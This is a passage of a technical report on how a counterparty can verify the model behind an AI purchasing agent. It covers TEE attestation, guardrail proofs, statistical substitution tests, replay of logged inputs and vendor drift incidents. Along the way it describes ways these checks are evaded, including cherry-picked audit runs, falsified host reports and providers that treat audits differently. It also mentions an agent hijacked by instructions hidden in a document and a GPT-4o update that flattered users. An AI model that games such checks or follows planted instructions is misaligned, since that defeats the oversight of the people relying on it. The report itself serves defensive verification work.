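| `allowed-apis` | The outside services that the agent may call | Judging what the agent can do |
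| `ai-sbom-ref` | A list of the agent's software, or a link to one | Looking for known security flaws |

The draft has no claim for the system prompt, listing it only as a possible later addition, so Northgate would have to add its own field for the prompt's hash. The `input-policy-digest` claim is not a substitute because it describes the setting in which the agent may operate, such as a region, rather than how the agent should bargain.

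Agents often use several models, and the draft gives each one its own entry inside the token. If Northgate's agent read scanned quotations with one model and negotiated with another, the valve maker could accept a change to the reading model but object to a change to the negotiating model. By default, the whole token is rejected if any part fails a check.

For a closed model that the agent reaches over the internet, the draft recommends giving the model's identifier, which the counterparty can match against a statement from the provider. This is sensible, but the counterparty then has only the identifier and the provider's statement as evidence of which model is running. The draft is also an individual proposal, and its February 2026 version was set to expire on 27 August.

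In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) build a fuller system around the same idea. An organisation writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into its agent's identity token. Each request then carries a report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving organisation compares the two. In tests with 14 kinds of attack, the system stopped 100% of model swaps with the model check and 0% without it. When the check was absent, the replacement model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the job, and nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap.

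The 100% figure does not show that the system could catch a dishonest deployer. Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations inside a single program, and the check compared two values held by that program. No hardware measured anything and nobody signed a report. The comparison took 0.2 microseconds, about a millionth of the time Omega needs to attest one input and output. Nguyen and Husain have also released a package for real use, but it relies on a report from the computer that hosts the calling agent. Northgate or a compromised host could falsify that report. The package would therefore catch an honest mistake like the engineer's if the host reported the model it was actually using.

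### When nobody outside can inspect the weights

Now suppose the model is closed, and its provider runs it in a TEE and lets customers see the reports. The valve maker can't download the weights and compute a reference value, so, as Imamura points out, it learns only that "something with this digest" (a hash) is running.

The valve maker can still compare the hash with last month's, and if the two match, it can rely on its eight months of experience with the model. But it can't tell from the hash whether a model breaks 5% of its deals or 30%. For that, it needs somebody it trusts to have tested the weights with that hash.

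Imamura proposes running the test in a TEE as well. The provider loads its secret weights into a protected area with a public testing program, which hashes the weights, runs the test and puts the hash, the test's settings and the score in a signed report. Later, the server that runs the agent reports the hash of its own weights. If the two hashes match, the valve maker knows the model it is dealing with got that score, although it has never seen the weights. The provider can reuse the test report for every server that runs the same weights.

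For the purchasing agent, the test could be the hundred simulated orders from Northgate's disclosure. The testing program would need to load Northgate's prompt as well as the weights.

The deployer can still choose which results to show. Suppose an agent keeps 90% of its deals on average. In one test of a hundred orders, it has about a 6% chance of keeping 95 or more. If Northgate runs the test twenty times, it has about a 70% chance of getting at least one such score, and all twenty reports would be genuine. Imamura therefore advises the party relying on the test to specify the settings it requires. The valve maker could go further by sending its own fresh set of orders and accepting only the first result.

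Imamura's prototype is much simpler than this. It runs a security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel processor's protected area and signs the findings. Testing a language model would require a GPU in confidential mode, which Imamura describes but did not build. If the chip maker withdraws trust in a firmware version because of a security flaw, reports signed under that version no longer pass verification, and the provider has to run the tests again.

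### An attested harness with the model elsewhere

Northgate's actual agent calls Claude over the internet. Northgate can run its own harness in a TEE, but the model would still run on Anthropic's servers, so attesting the harness proves nothing about the weights there.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system so that a deployer could prove its agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. An open-source wrapper containing the guardrail runs in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The deployer's private agent loads inside the wrapper afterwards, so the TEE's report covers the wrapper's code but reveals nothing about the agent. For each response, the TEE signs the wrapper's hash together with a hash of the request and the response.

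The researchers changed the guardrail's code ten times, the signed report 100 times and the agent's response 100 times, and verification caught every change. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took about 5. Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. The TEE also needed a machine with more memory, so the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, at $0.192 instead of about one cent.

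The agent's model was GPT-5.1, which the wrapper called through OpenAI's API. One of the two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, is also a language model, and the wrapper called it through another outside service. The report therefore showed that the wrapper had asked for a safety check, but not which weights had carried it out. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test, and a malicious deployer could study the open-source guardrail to find ways past it. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their proof as a proof of safety.

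A harness in a TEE can still show the valve maker which model Northgate's agent requested, if the measured code contains the model name `claude-sonnet-4-6` and connects only to a server that proves it is Anthropic's. That would have exposed the engineer's switch, because changing the name would have changed the hash. The valve maker would still have to trust Anthropic to serve the requested model, but it would no longer have to trust Northgate about the request. The model name must be in the part that the TEE measures. In Jin and colleagues' design, the report would not cover a name inside the private agent.

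The private agent must also be unable to tamper with the wrapper. If it can run its own commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the wrapper's hash. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the deployer later load only prompts, which can't run as programs.

### After the measurement

An agent's conduct can change while its weights and system prompt stay exactly as the server measured them. Everything the agent reads during a negotiation can affect what it does next, including suppliers' messages, attached documents and its own notes from past orders. Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent that an attacker hijacks mid-session with instructions hidden in a document. The agent then works for the attacker, even though its model hash still matches and every signature is still valid.

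Checking the model and prompt helps little here, as Nguyen and Husain's simulation illustrates. Their agents withstood hidden instructions in 51% of trials with no security checks and in 52% with all of them on. How often an agent withstood the attack depended mostly on which model it ran. Two models never did, while another did 93% of the time.

Including the agent's memory in the measurements would not solve the problem, because the valve maker couldn't tell from a changed hash whether a new note was harmless or harmful.

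A better approach is to attest a rule that holds whatever the model decides. Omega checks each of an agent's actions against a written policy, using software that the agent can't reach. The policy can list the tools an agent may call, limit how often it calls them and restrict the values it passes to them. Northgate could use such a policy to block any order above $20,000, and could have the harness hold each order until the supplier has confirmed the delivery address. If the valve maker can read these rules and check their hash, it knows that they apply under any model and after any conversation. The address rule would have prevented the order with the unconfirmed address even if the valve maker had never learned that the model had changed. Such rules can't make an agent bargain fairly or keep its word, so the valve maker still has a reason to ask about the model.

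Attestation also doesn't identify a particular instance. Northgate could run the same software on two hundred servers, and they would all produce matching measurements. If a supplier needs to know that it is dealing with the same instance as yesterday, the agent has to keep a key or an identifier from one session to the next.

### Whom the valve maker has to trust

Attestation lets the valve maker rely mainly on the chip makers and on whoever publishes the reference values, instead of trusting Northgate as it had to with a signed card. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists the parts of the chip maker's work it has to trust, which are the master keys behind every signature, the firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through things like timing). Someone who stole a master key could sign reports for machines that don't exist. Such a theft is far less likely than carelessness by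 an engineer at Northgate, but it would affect every agent that relied on those chips.

Some services also depend on another company. In the Amazon service that Jin and colleagues used, Amazon's own software takes the measurements, so the valve maker would have to trust Amazon. On servers with Intel processors, Cohere's customers rely on Intel to compare the measurements with the approved values. Intel offers proof that this checking service is itself running unaltered in a TEE.

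The publisher of the reference values needs more scrutiny, because it may be the party the valve maker is trying to check. If Northgate publishes the approved hash for its own closed harness, it can approve a harness that misreports the model. Northgate can address this by publishing source code that always builds to the same file, so that others can compute the hash themselves. Cohere says it does this for its own service, and that it signs every set of reference values and records it in a public log. But when the service launched in September 2026, Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company was still planning to open the full serving software. A customer should check that someone has rebuilt the software and got the same hash.

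Physical access is a more serious weakness, because attackers who had it have forged attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these products to withstand such attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* similarly says that TEEs in general are designed to stop hostile software rather than physical attacks, so anyone relying on a report has to judge separately whether the machine is physically secure.

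So it matters to the valve maker who hosts the server. If Northgate keeps it in its own office, the company with a motive to cheat has physical access to the machine. Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a large cloud provider with guarded data centres. But a report that identifies the software and the chip may not show which building the chip is in, so the valve maker would probably need the cloud provider to confirm that it hosts the machine. Forging a report would hardly be worth the trouble for a $2,000 order, but a supplier taking million-dollar orders should ask for that confirmation.

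### Who offers attested inference

A deployer can rent the basic hardware from large cloud companies. Jin and colleagues used Amazon's, and Imamura ran his prototype on Microsoft's. The deployer has to supply the model, so this method suits open-weight models and a company's own models.

Attesting a closed model requires the provider's cooperation. *From Models to Services* calls this a decisive limitation, because the customer can neither turn on a TEE nor check its report unless the provider makes attestation available. Attestation also depends on which chips the provider uses. According to *FlashProve-Next*, this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and both Google and Anthropic run models on chips other than NVIDIA's.

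Several companies already run attested services, mainly to protect their users' privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests from Apple devices, and *From Models to Services* cites it as a production system that combines hardware attestation with published software images. Meta's Private Processing does similar work for WhatsApp. Both services provide evidence for the user's device to check before it sends private data. A supplier that receives a message written with either service takes no part in that check.

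Cohere comes closer to what Northgate would need. On 16 September 2026 it launched an encrypted version of Model Vault, which gives each business customer its own deployment. Kerner reports that existing customers paid nothing extra at launch. The service started in the United States, with Europe and Canada to follow. Cohere offers customised versions of its models, some open models from other developers, and its own models for search, document reading, speech recognition and coding. Each runs on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the GPU can hold fewer than 80 billion parameters, so the largest models would not fit.

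A program on the customer's side checks the evidence at the start of every session and does not connect if any check fails. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* explains that any change to the model, the software or the configuration changes the measurements. If Cohere swapped the model without registering new reference values, the program would stop sending requests. Each response also comes with a certificate that the customer can keep.

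Whether Northgate could usefully pass that evidence on to the valve maker depends on the processor. On Intel servers, Intel signs the result of the check, and anyone can verify its signature with a public key. On AMD servers, the checking program signs the result itself, with a key that exists only while the program is running on the customer's machine. Cohere describes the AMD result as a record of the program's own check, not a credential from a third party. If Northgate forwarded that record, the valve maker would again have to take Northgate's word, so it would need the original evidence from the hardware.

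Even Intel's signature would cover only Cohere's side. Northgate's system prompt, harness and tools would be on its own servers, and it could forward a genuine certificate with an order that a different model had written. To prevent this, Northgate could run its harness and Cohere's checking program in a confidential VM. The valve maker would attest that VM and see from the measured code that it accepts answers only from a model server that passes the check. The code could also require particular reference values, which would fix the model version. The harness could then sign each order with a key created inside the VM, which would let the valve maker connect the order to both the prompt and the model.

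## Checking a declared model without special hardware

Attestation depends on the provider's cooperation. Without that cooperation, someone who doubts a declared model can test whether the answers look like that model's, or rerun logged inputs on a genuine copy and compare the outputs. A willing provider could also prove the computation mathematically, without a special chip.

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one declared, and it could happen at several points behind the purchasing agent. Northgate could request a cheaper model than its card names, as its engineer did on 5 December. If Northgate bought access through a gateway, a company that resells many providers' models through one connection, the gateway could send the requests to a cheaper model. The provider could also substitute a cheaper model itself. Most of the research assumes that the tester is a paying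 customer, who can send as many test questions as it can afford.

### Testing the answers

A counterparty can put little weight on what an agent says about which model it is, because the deployer writes the system prompt and can use it to change the answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models to identify themselves. The models usually named their family and maker correctly, but fewer than 5% of questions about their size or numerical precision got a reliable answer. When the researchers added a system prompt telling other models that they were Llama, the models generally said they were.

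A better test is based on how the model writes. A language model builds an answer from tokens (words or pieces of words), usually choosing each one at random from a weighted list. The same model therefore rarely gives the same long answer twice, so a tester has to compare many answers and check whether they differ from the declared model's by more than chance would explain.

A good test has a low false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags an honest service, and high power, the chance that it flags a dishonest one. Neither is enough alone, since a test that flagged every service would have perfect power.

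Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set the pattern for later work. They sent 25 prompts to a service and to a reference copy, which is a copy of the declared model that the tester knows to be genuine. They scored the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token. Then they calculated:

distance = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

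Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If one answer from each also match at 20 positions on average, the distance is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0, as expected when both run the same model. If one answer from each match at only 12, the distance is 20 + 20 − 24 = 16. To see whether chance could produce a distance of 16, the tester can mix all the answers, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance that large, the test flags the service.

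The test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that the researchers had watermarked or quantised (stored at lower numerical precision to save memory), using an average of ten answers per prompt. It detected every swap between unrelated models, and detected some swaps within the Llama family about three quarters of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a model), at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the Llama weights Meta had published.

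The companies behind those 11 endpoints did not necessarily swap the model, because a watermark or a badly implemented setting can also change the answers. But serving settings are part of a model version, so a customer who paid for full precision and got a quantised copy did not get the declared version.

The test weakens quickly when a service uses a substitute model for only some of its answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from quantised copies. When 20% came from the copies, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. For smaller models, its power was below 20% even when every answer came from a quantised copy.

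### Using the declared model to score the answers

If the tester has the declared model's weights, it can calculate how likely that model was to write each answer. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 100 ordinary user questions to a service, once each, and had a reference copy of the declared model answer each question 100 times. They scored every answer by where its tokens ranked among the reference copy's predictions for each next token. For each question, they then ranked the service's score against the scores of the 100 reference answers.

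If the service runs the declared model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in that ranking, so the ranks should spread evenly over 100 questions. Ranks from a different model bunch together. The questions look like normal traffic, so a provider can't easily recognise the audit.

The test's power depended heavily on what had changed. Across substitution shares from 0% to 100%, power averaged 64% for a 4-bit copy of a Llama model, 39% for a 4-bit copy of Gemma, and about 5% for 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. It was 86% to 90% against hidden system prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards.

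Zhu and colleagues also found a trivial cause of false alarms. One commercial service dropped the space at the start of each Mistral answer, so the older test, which compares answers position by position, flagged the service every time. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

Honest services differ in more than spaces. They choose their own temperature (how random the model's choices are), penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without saying so. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tries to allow for these choices. It works in three steps:

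1. The tester sends 200 prompts, once each, and gives every answer a score: (how surprising the answer is to the declared model − how surprising that model expects its own answer to be) ÷ the standard deviation.
2. The tester finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch come closest to cancelling out. This removes shifts that affect all the answers alike, as most honest settings do.
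3. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce.

Suppose the expected total surprise under the declared model is 40, with a standard deviation of 5, and an answer's total is 58. That is 18 ÷ 5 = 3.6 standard deviations above the expected value, so the answer counts as strange. To set the limit on strange answers, the researchers simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations and used the most lenient result. For short answers from one model, the limit was 7 in 200, so eight strange answers would raise an alarm.

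Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and the false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on each. They then simulated services that replaced 10% of answers, using various substitute models and two ways of sending requests. The test detected the substitutions with probability at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. With the same limits on honest variation, the researchers' adapted versions of the two older tests caught none of the 10% substitutions tried with short answers.

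In all three settings where API-TAIL fell short, the substitute was the previous release of the declared model. With short answers, the power was 0.33 or 0.42, depending on who served the old release. With long answers from the developer's own platform, it was zero, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. This weakness matters for checking a declared version, because a deployer that is slow to update will be running the previous release.

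### Testing a closed model

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate Claude's token probabilities, so neither the rank test nor API-TAIL works on it. Some providers return token probabilities with their answers, and Cai and colleagues found these more revealing than text alone. Their March 2025 survey found that Anthropic returned none. Even with these probabilities, a tester would need a reference copy of the model for comparison.

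*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test that needs only text. The tester asks the model for random digits, coin flips or short random strings, because each model deviates from randomness in its own way. The tester first collects answers from a trusted source of the declared model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. For a closed model, the trusted source can be the provider's own service.

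IRIS also estimates what share of requests went to a substitute:

share = (odd answers from the service − odd answers from the real model) ÷ (odd answers from the substitute − odd answers from the real model)

If the declared model gives an odd answer 2% of the time, the substitute 62% and the service 20%, the substitute's share of the answers is (20 − 2) ÷ (62 − 2), or 30%. In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Those figures cover only pairs of models that a trial run had shown to be different enough. When the substitute was already known, IRIS estimated its share to within four percentage points.

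Zhang and colleagues also used IRIS to compare companies that served the same model. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs because their precision and low-level software differed, so a tester has to choose its trusted source carefully.

### What an alarm is worth

If 50 of 1,000 providers substitute another model, API-TAIL's detection rate of 0.69 and false-alarm rate of 0.069 mean that the test would flag about 34 of the 50 dishonest providers and about 66 of the 950 honest ones. A flagged provider therefore has only about a 34% chance of having substituted its model. If the tester audits those 100 providers again and the second result is independent of the first, the test would flag about 24 dishonest and 4.5 honest ones, raising the chance to about 84% for those flagged twice.

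After a single audit with no alarm, the chance falls from 5% to 1.7%, provided that the service did not recognise the audit.

The 34% figure is pessimistic because it combines the power from the Qwen tests with the worst false-alarm rate from the Gemma tests. With long answers from Qwen, the power against the main substitute was 0.69 and no honest endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 0.002, so one alarm would imply about a 95% chance of substitution. With long answers from Gemma, the power was 1.00, and the false-alarm rate of 0.069 came from a single endpoint. The average rate over all nine honest Gemma endpoints was 0.009, which would put the chance of substitution after one alarm at about 85% for a provider picked at random.

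The 84% figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because two audits of the same service are rarely independent. Mei and colleagues set aside one endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. Their test flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

Suppose 5% of providers substitute another model, 5% are honest but add an unusual system prompt like that one, and the other 90% are honest and add no such prompt. With the long-answer figures for Qwen, one alarm implies a 40% chance of substitution. After a second alarm the chance falls to 33%, because an honest provider with an unusual prompt is more likely to set off the test than a provider that partially substitutes. A tester who gets one alarm would therefore learn more from asking about the system prompt or using a different kind of test than from repeating the same one.

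A dishonest provider can also weaken these tests, for example by substituting another model less often or by treating suspected audits differently from ordinary requests. Zhu and colleagues had not tried their test against a provider that knew how it worked. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software method could reliably catch a provider determined to cheat. API-TAIL and IRIS are better at finding partial substitution, but a pass is much weaker evidence when the provider has a reason to prepare for the audit.

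### Substitution among resellers

The 5% in the calculation is an assumption, and the true share may be far higher among some resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These services resell access to well-known models in places where the official provider doesn't sell it, and they don't document where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 of these services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested three of the most popular, with eight models each.

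Of those 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with a library of answers from known models. Two of the services selling GPT-5 gave answers that best matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The researchers also ran the test on endpoints they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. If nearly half the endpoints in a market substitute another model, an endpoint that fails a test this accurate has a more than 95% chance of being one of them.

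Four of the 11 failures are hard to explain as cheating because the best match was a larger or newer model than the one the service sold, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to do that, so these may be routing mistakes or errors in the test. Zhang and colleagues say that a mismatch does not establish intent.

A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee normal performance either. On all three services, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model's fingerprint, but it answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% on Google's official service. That drop would matter more to a counterparty than whether the model's name was right. The researchers could not establish its cause.

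Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways. They trained classifiers on answers from official services and applied them to 275 answers per model from each gateway. For GPT-5, the share of answers the classifier recognised as GPT-5 ranged from 13% to 97% across gateways, compared with 97% for OpenAI's own service. For Claude Sonnet 4, which six of the gateways offered, the share ranged from 58% to 97%. None of the gateways' public documents disclosed any model substitution.

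A gateway that added instructions or cut off part of the prompt could also confuse the classifier, so a share of 58% doesn't mean that 42% of the answers came from another model. The best gateways came close to the official services, so reselling doesn't have to change the answers. If Northgate buys Claude through a gateway, the valve maker has good reason to ask which one. Both studies used the official providers as the standard of comparison, and neither tested whether those providers substitute models.

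### Why a counterparty is worse placed than a customer

The valve maker can't send 200 test questions to the purchasing agent. At five messages per order and one order a day, it needs forty days to collect 200 answers, and Northgate might change the model in the meantime. The valve maker also can't choose the questions, because a well-built purchasing agent should ignore a supplier that asks it for random digits.

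The valve maker also has nothing suitable to compare the messages with. A rented copy of `claude-sonnet-4-6` would lack Northgate's prompt, tools and notes, so it would write differently even if the declaration were true. The endpoint that API-TAIL flagged in up to 99% of audits added only a system prompt, and a purchasing agent's instructions probably change its writing much more than a default prompt does.

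The valve maker can, however, compare the agent's current messages with earlier ones. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference set can come from the same service at an earlier date, in which case the tester needs no weights. Eight months of messages would give the valve maker a baseline, and Northgate's other suppliers could add theirs to build up a sample faster. But the messages answer different quotations, so the valve maker would have to compare similar orders. A difference would show that something had changed, though not whether it was the model, the prompt or the market for valves. To decide how to trade after a change, the valve maker would do better to test how the agent behaves than to identify the model.

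An auditor could run a test that the valve maker can't, if Northgate gave it the system prompt and access to the same gateway account. The auditor could send 200 realistic quotations with that prompt, both through the account and directly to Anthropic, and compare the responses. This would catch a gateway that swapped the model, but not Northgate using a different account for real orders, so the auditor also needs records of what the agent did.

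### Running logged inputs again

Suppose the valve maker disputes an order from 5 December. If Northgate logged everything the model received, an arbitrator could give the same input to the declared model and compare the answers. The log would have to include the system prompt, the quotation, the agent's notes, its tool results, the serving settings and the seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices).

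Even an honest re-run may not produce the same text, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 1000 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 1000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001. GPUs add a great many values, and the order can vary with the chip, the software and the other requests they are handling.

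The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows may change too. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with randomness turned off, and none of the answers exactly matched the ones they generated themselves.

A checker can test a logged answer by feeding it through the declared model and comparing each token with the one the model would have chosen at that point. Because the checker doesn't generate a new answer, a mismatch at one token doesn't affect the comparison at the next. *DiFR* (2025) treats this as a statistical test. The provider commits to exact weights, precision, sampling rules and seed, and the checker assumes that any mismatch is harmless rounding unless the mismatches are too great. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) cites a finding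 from this work that more than 98% of tokens match when the sampling settings are fixed.

*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider record a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it writes. The fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences that would completely change an ordinary hash, so the checker can repeat the calculation on another kind of GPU and still get a match. It takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 3.4 kilobytes for a 400-token message. In the developers' experiments, it caught every change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

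Checking an answer is much faster than generating one, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check work done on untrusted computers. The checks ran up to 100 times faster than generating the output, and the project could save more time by checking only a random sample. If a provider cheats on 10% of its answers, a checker who picks 30 at random has about a 96% chance of catching at least one. The provider doesn't know in advance which answers the checker will pick, so it has to be honest on all of them to be safe.

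These methods require the declared model's weights. For Claude, only Anthropic could do the checking, unless it let an auditor work on its machines.

### Re-running a closed model

An arbitrator can still send the logged input to Anthropic's ordinary service and compare the new output with the logged one, as long as the company offers the model. Zhou measured how well this might work for nine models by repeating prompts at temperature zero and counting the share of characters that matched, position by position. Two answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched at 98.7% of positions on average, two from Claude Sonnet 4 at 82.3%, and two from Kimi K2.5 at only 16.9%. Answers from different models matched at 11.4%.

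A re-run could therefore be good evidence about Haiku but almost useless for checking Kimi. Zhou's best single cut-off for telling models apart was a match of 14.6%, and many re-runs of Kimi would fall below that even when the declared model was correct. An agent that needs to prove its model later would do better to use one that reliably gives the same output for the same input, and to log short structured messages where it can.

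Zhou also calculates how much a series of successful checks proves. If a substitute gave noticeably different answers on a share *e* of requests, it would pass *n* random checks with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A checker can therefore be 99% confident that *e* is below about 9% after 50 straight passes, and below 2.3% after 200. The checks must resemble the agent's real work, because a substitute could behave normally on the test questions and differently elsewhere.

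Honest agents would struggle to meet this standard. If the right model passes each check 95% of the time, it has less than an 8% chance of passing all 50. The checker therefore has to allow some failures, which either weakens the guarantee or requires more checks.

The re-run is reliable only if the log is accurate, and Northgate could change the logged input until the declared model produced something like the disputed order. Zhou proposes that whoever sends a message sign a hash of it. The valve maker's signature would protect its quotation, and the salted hash it received with the order would protect the system prompt. The agent's notes and tool results come from Northgate's side, so Northgate should send a salted hash of those with each order too.

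Sub-agents cause a similar problem. If the purchasing agent got its price target from another agent that nobody can check, a re-run shows only that the purchasing agent handled that target as the declared model would. Zhou proves that one uncheckable agent in a chain has this effect on every agent after it. A deployer should therefore put its most repeatable models in the middle of a chain, or have a person review the uncheckable agent's output.

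### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference could show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that, much like a hash, ties it to those weights. When the model answers, the provider's software translates the calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a proof that they hold for the committed weights, the input and the answer. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or running the model.

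This would suit closed models well, but producing the proofs takes a great deal of computing. Cai and colleagues, citing the 2024 system zkLLM, say the overhead is substantial for large models. According to Zhou, a later system, BAID, takes about 120 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 10 milliseconds to check it. If proving time grew in proportion to size, a model with 700 billion parameters would need more than three hours per proof. The valve maker could wait two minutes for a proof for a large order, but hardly three hours for each message in a negotiation.

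Zhou's own system proves much less but is about 690 times faster. A replay service runs the logged input again, and the proof shows that the original and repeated answers match closely enough, without revealing either. This takes 0.17 seconds for about 1,000 characters and 0.75 seconds for about 4,000. The checker has to trust that the replay service used the right model. The proof also convinces only the auditor it was made for, so the valve maker couldn't use it in court.

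As with attestation, the valve maker would need a statement from Anthropic that the committed weights are `claude-sonnet-4-6`. The order would also have to include the proved answer or a hash of it.

### Comparing the routes

Zhou treats attestation, re-running and cryptographic proofs as different ways to meet the same requirement, and has each agent's certificate list which one the agent supports. It would be sensible to add this to an agent card, so that a counterparty can see how strong the evidence could be before needing any. Zhou would also give less trust to agents that offer no way to repeat their work.

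For Northgate's agent, which runs on a closed model, signed logs and occasional re-runs by an auditor are the most practical choice. They cost little more than the extra model calls and would probably have exposed the engineer's smaller model, though only after the orders had gone out. Tests on outputs are more useful to Northgate itself, which can use them to check a gateway before signing a declaration that relies on it.

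| Check | What the checker needs | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sets of answers, Gao and colleagues | About 250 answers from the service and 250 from a genuine copy, or from the same service earlier | Under $1 | That the answers differ, whatever the cause; weak if only some come from a substitute |
| Ranking answers, Zhu and colleagues | 100 answers and the declared model's weights | 100 requests and 10,000 answers from the reference copy | That the service departs from the declared model; misses most 8-bit copies |
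| API-TAIL, Mei and colleagues | 200 answers and the declared model's weights | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 GPU minutes | Substitution of a tenth of answers, allowing for many honest settings; may miss the previous release |
| IRIS, Zhang and colleagues | Random strings from the service, a trusted source and likely substitutes | A number of requests that the tester calculates beforehand | Substitution, its approximate share and the likely substitute, even for closed models |
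| Re-running with fingerprints, *TOPLOC* | The weights, the full logged input and the provider's fingerprints | 258 bytes per 32 tokens; checking is much faster than writing | That a particular answer came from the declared model, prompt and precision |
| Re-sending logged inputs, Zhou | The full logged input and ordinary access to the model | One new answer per check | That logged answers resemble the declared model's, if that model repeats itself well |
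| Proof of the whole computation, as Zhou describes it | The provider's proof and its commitment to the weights | About 120 seconds per proof for a 7-billion-parameter model | That a particular answer came from the committed weights, which stay secret |

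## Responding when the version changes

The valve maker may learn from a card, a hardware report or an audit that the purchasing agent has changed, and it then has to decide how to treat the next order. Caution makes sense only if such changes often alter how an agent behaves. There is good evidence that they do, even when the model's name stays the same.

### Changes under an unchanged name

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same questions. Chance can hardly explain a drop that large. When the researchers asked the same version again, its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language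 Models*. Chen, Zaharia and Zou called the timing and nature of OpenAI's updates opaque.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested `gpt-5-chat-latest` twice, two months apart, in long conversations with a simulated user drifting into delusion. The balance between harmful and helpful replies reversed between the two tests. The sample was small and the human graders agreed only moderately, but a complete reversal is hard to attribute to grading.

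On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It launched the update after good results in automated tests and user trials, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off and none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day, so within five days users had used the new model, the same model with a new prompt, and the old model again. OpenAI published a full explanation on 2 May.

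Faults in a provider's servers can have similar effects. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's servers began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routine adjustment on 29 August made the fault worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. A customer whose request went to the wrong machine was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some customers had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic gave the dates of the fault on 9 September, five weeks after it began, in a notice recorded by Willison (2025). The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), linked to the postmortem on 17 September.

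In spring 2026, the cause was the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and told users in a dialog box.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The agent carried on working but increasingly forgot why it had made its choices.
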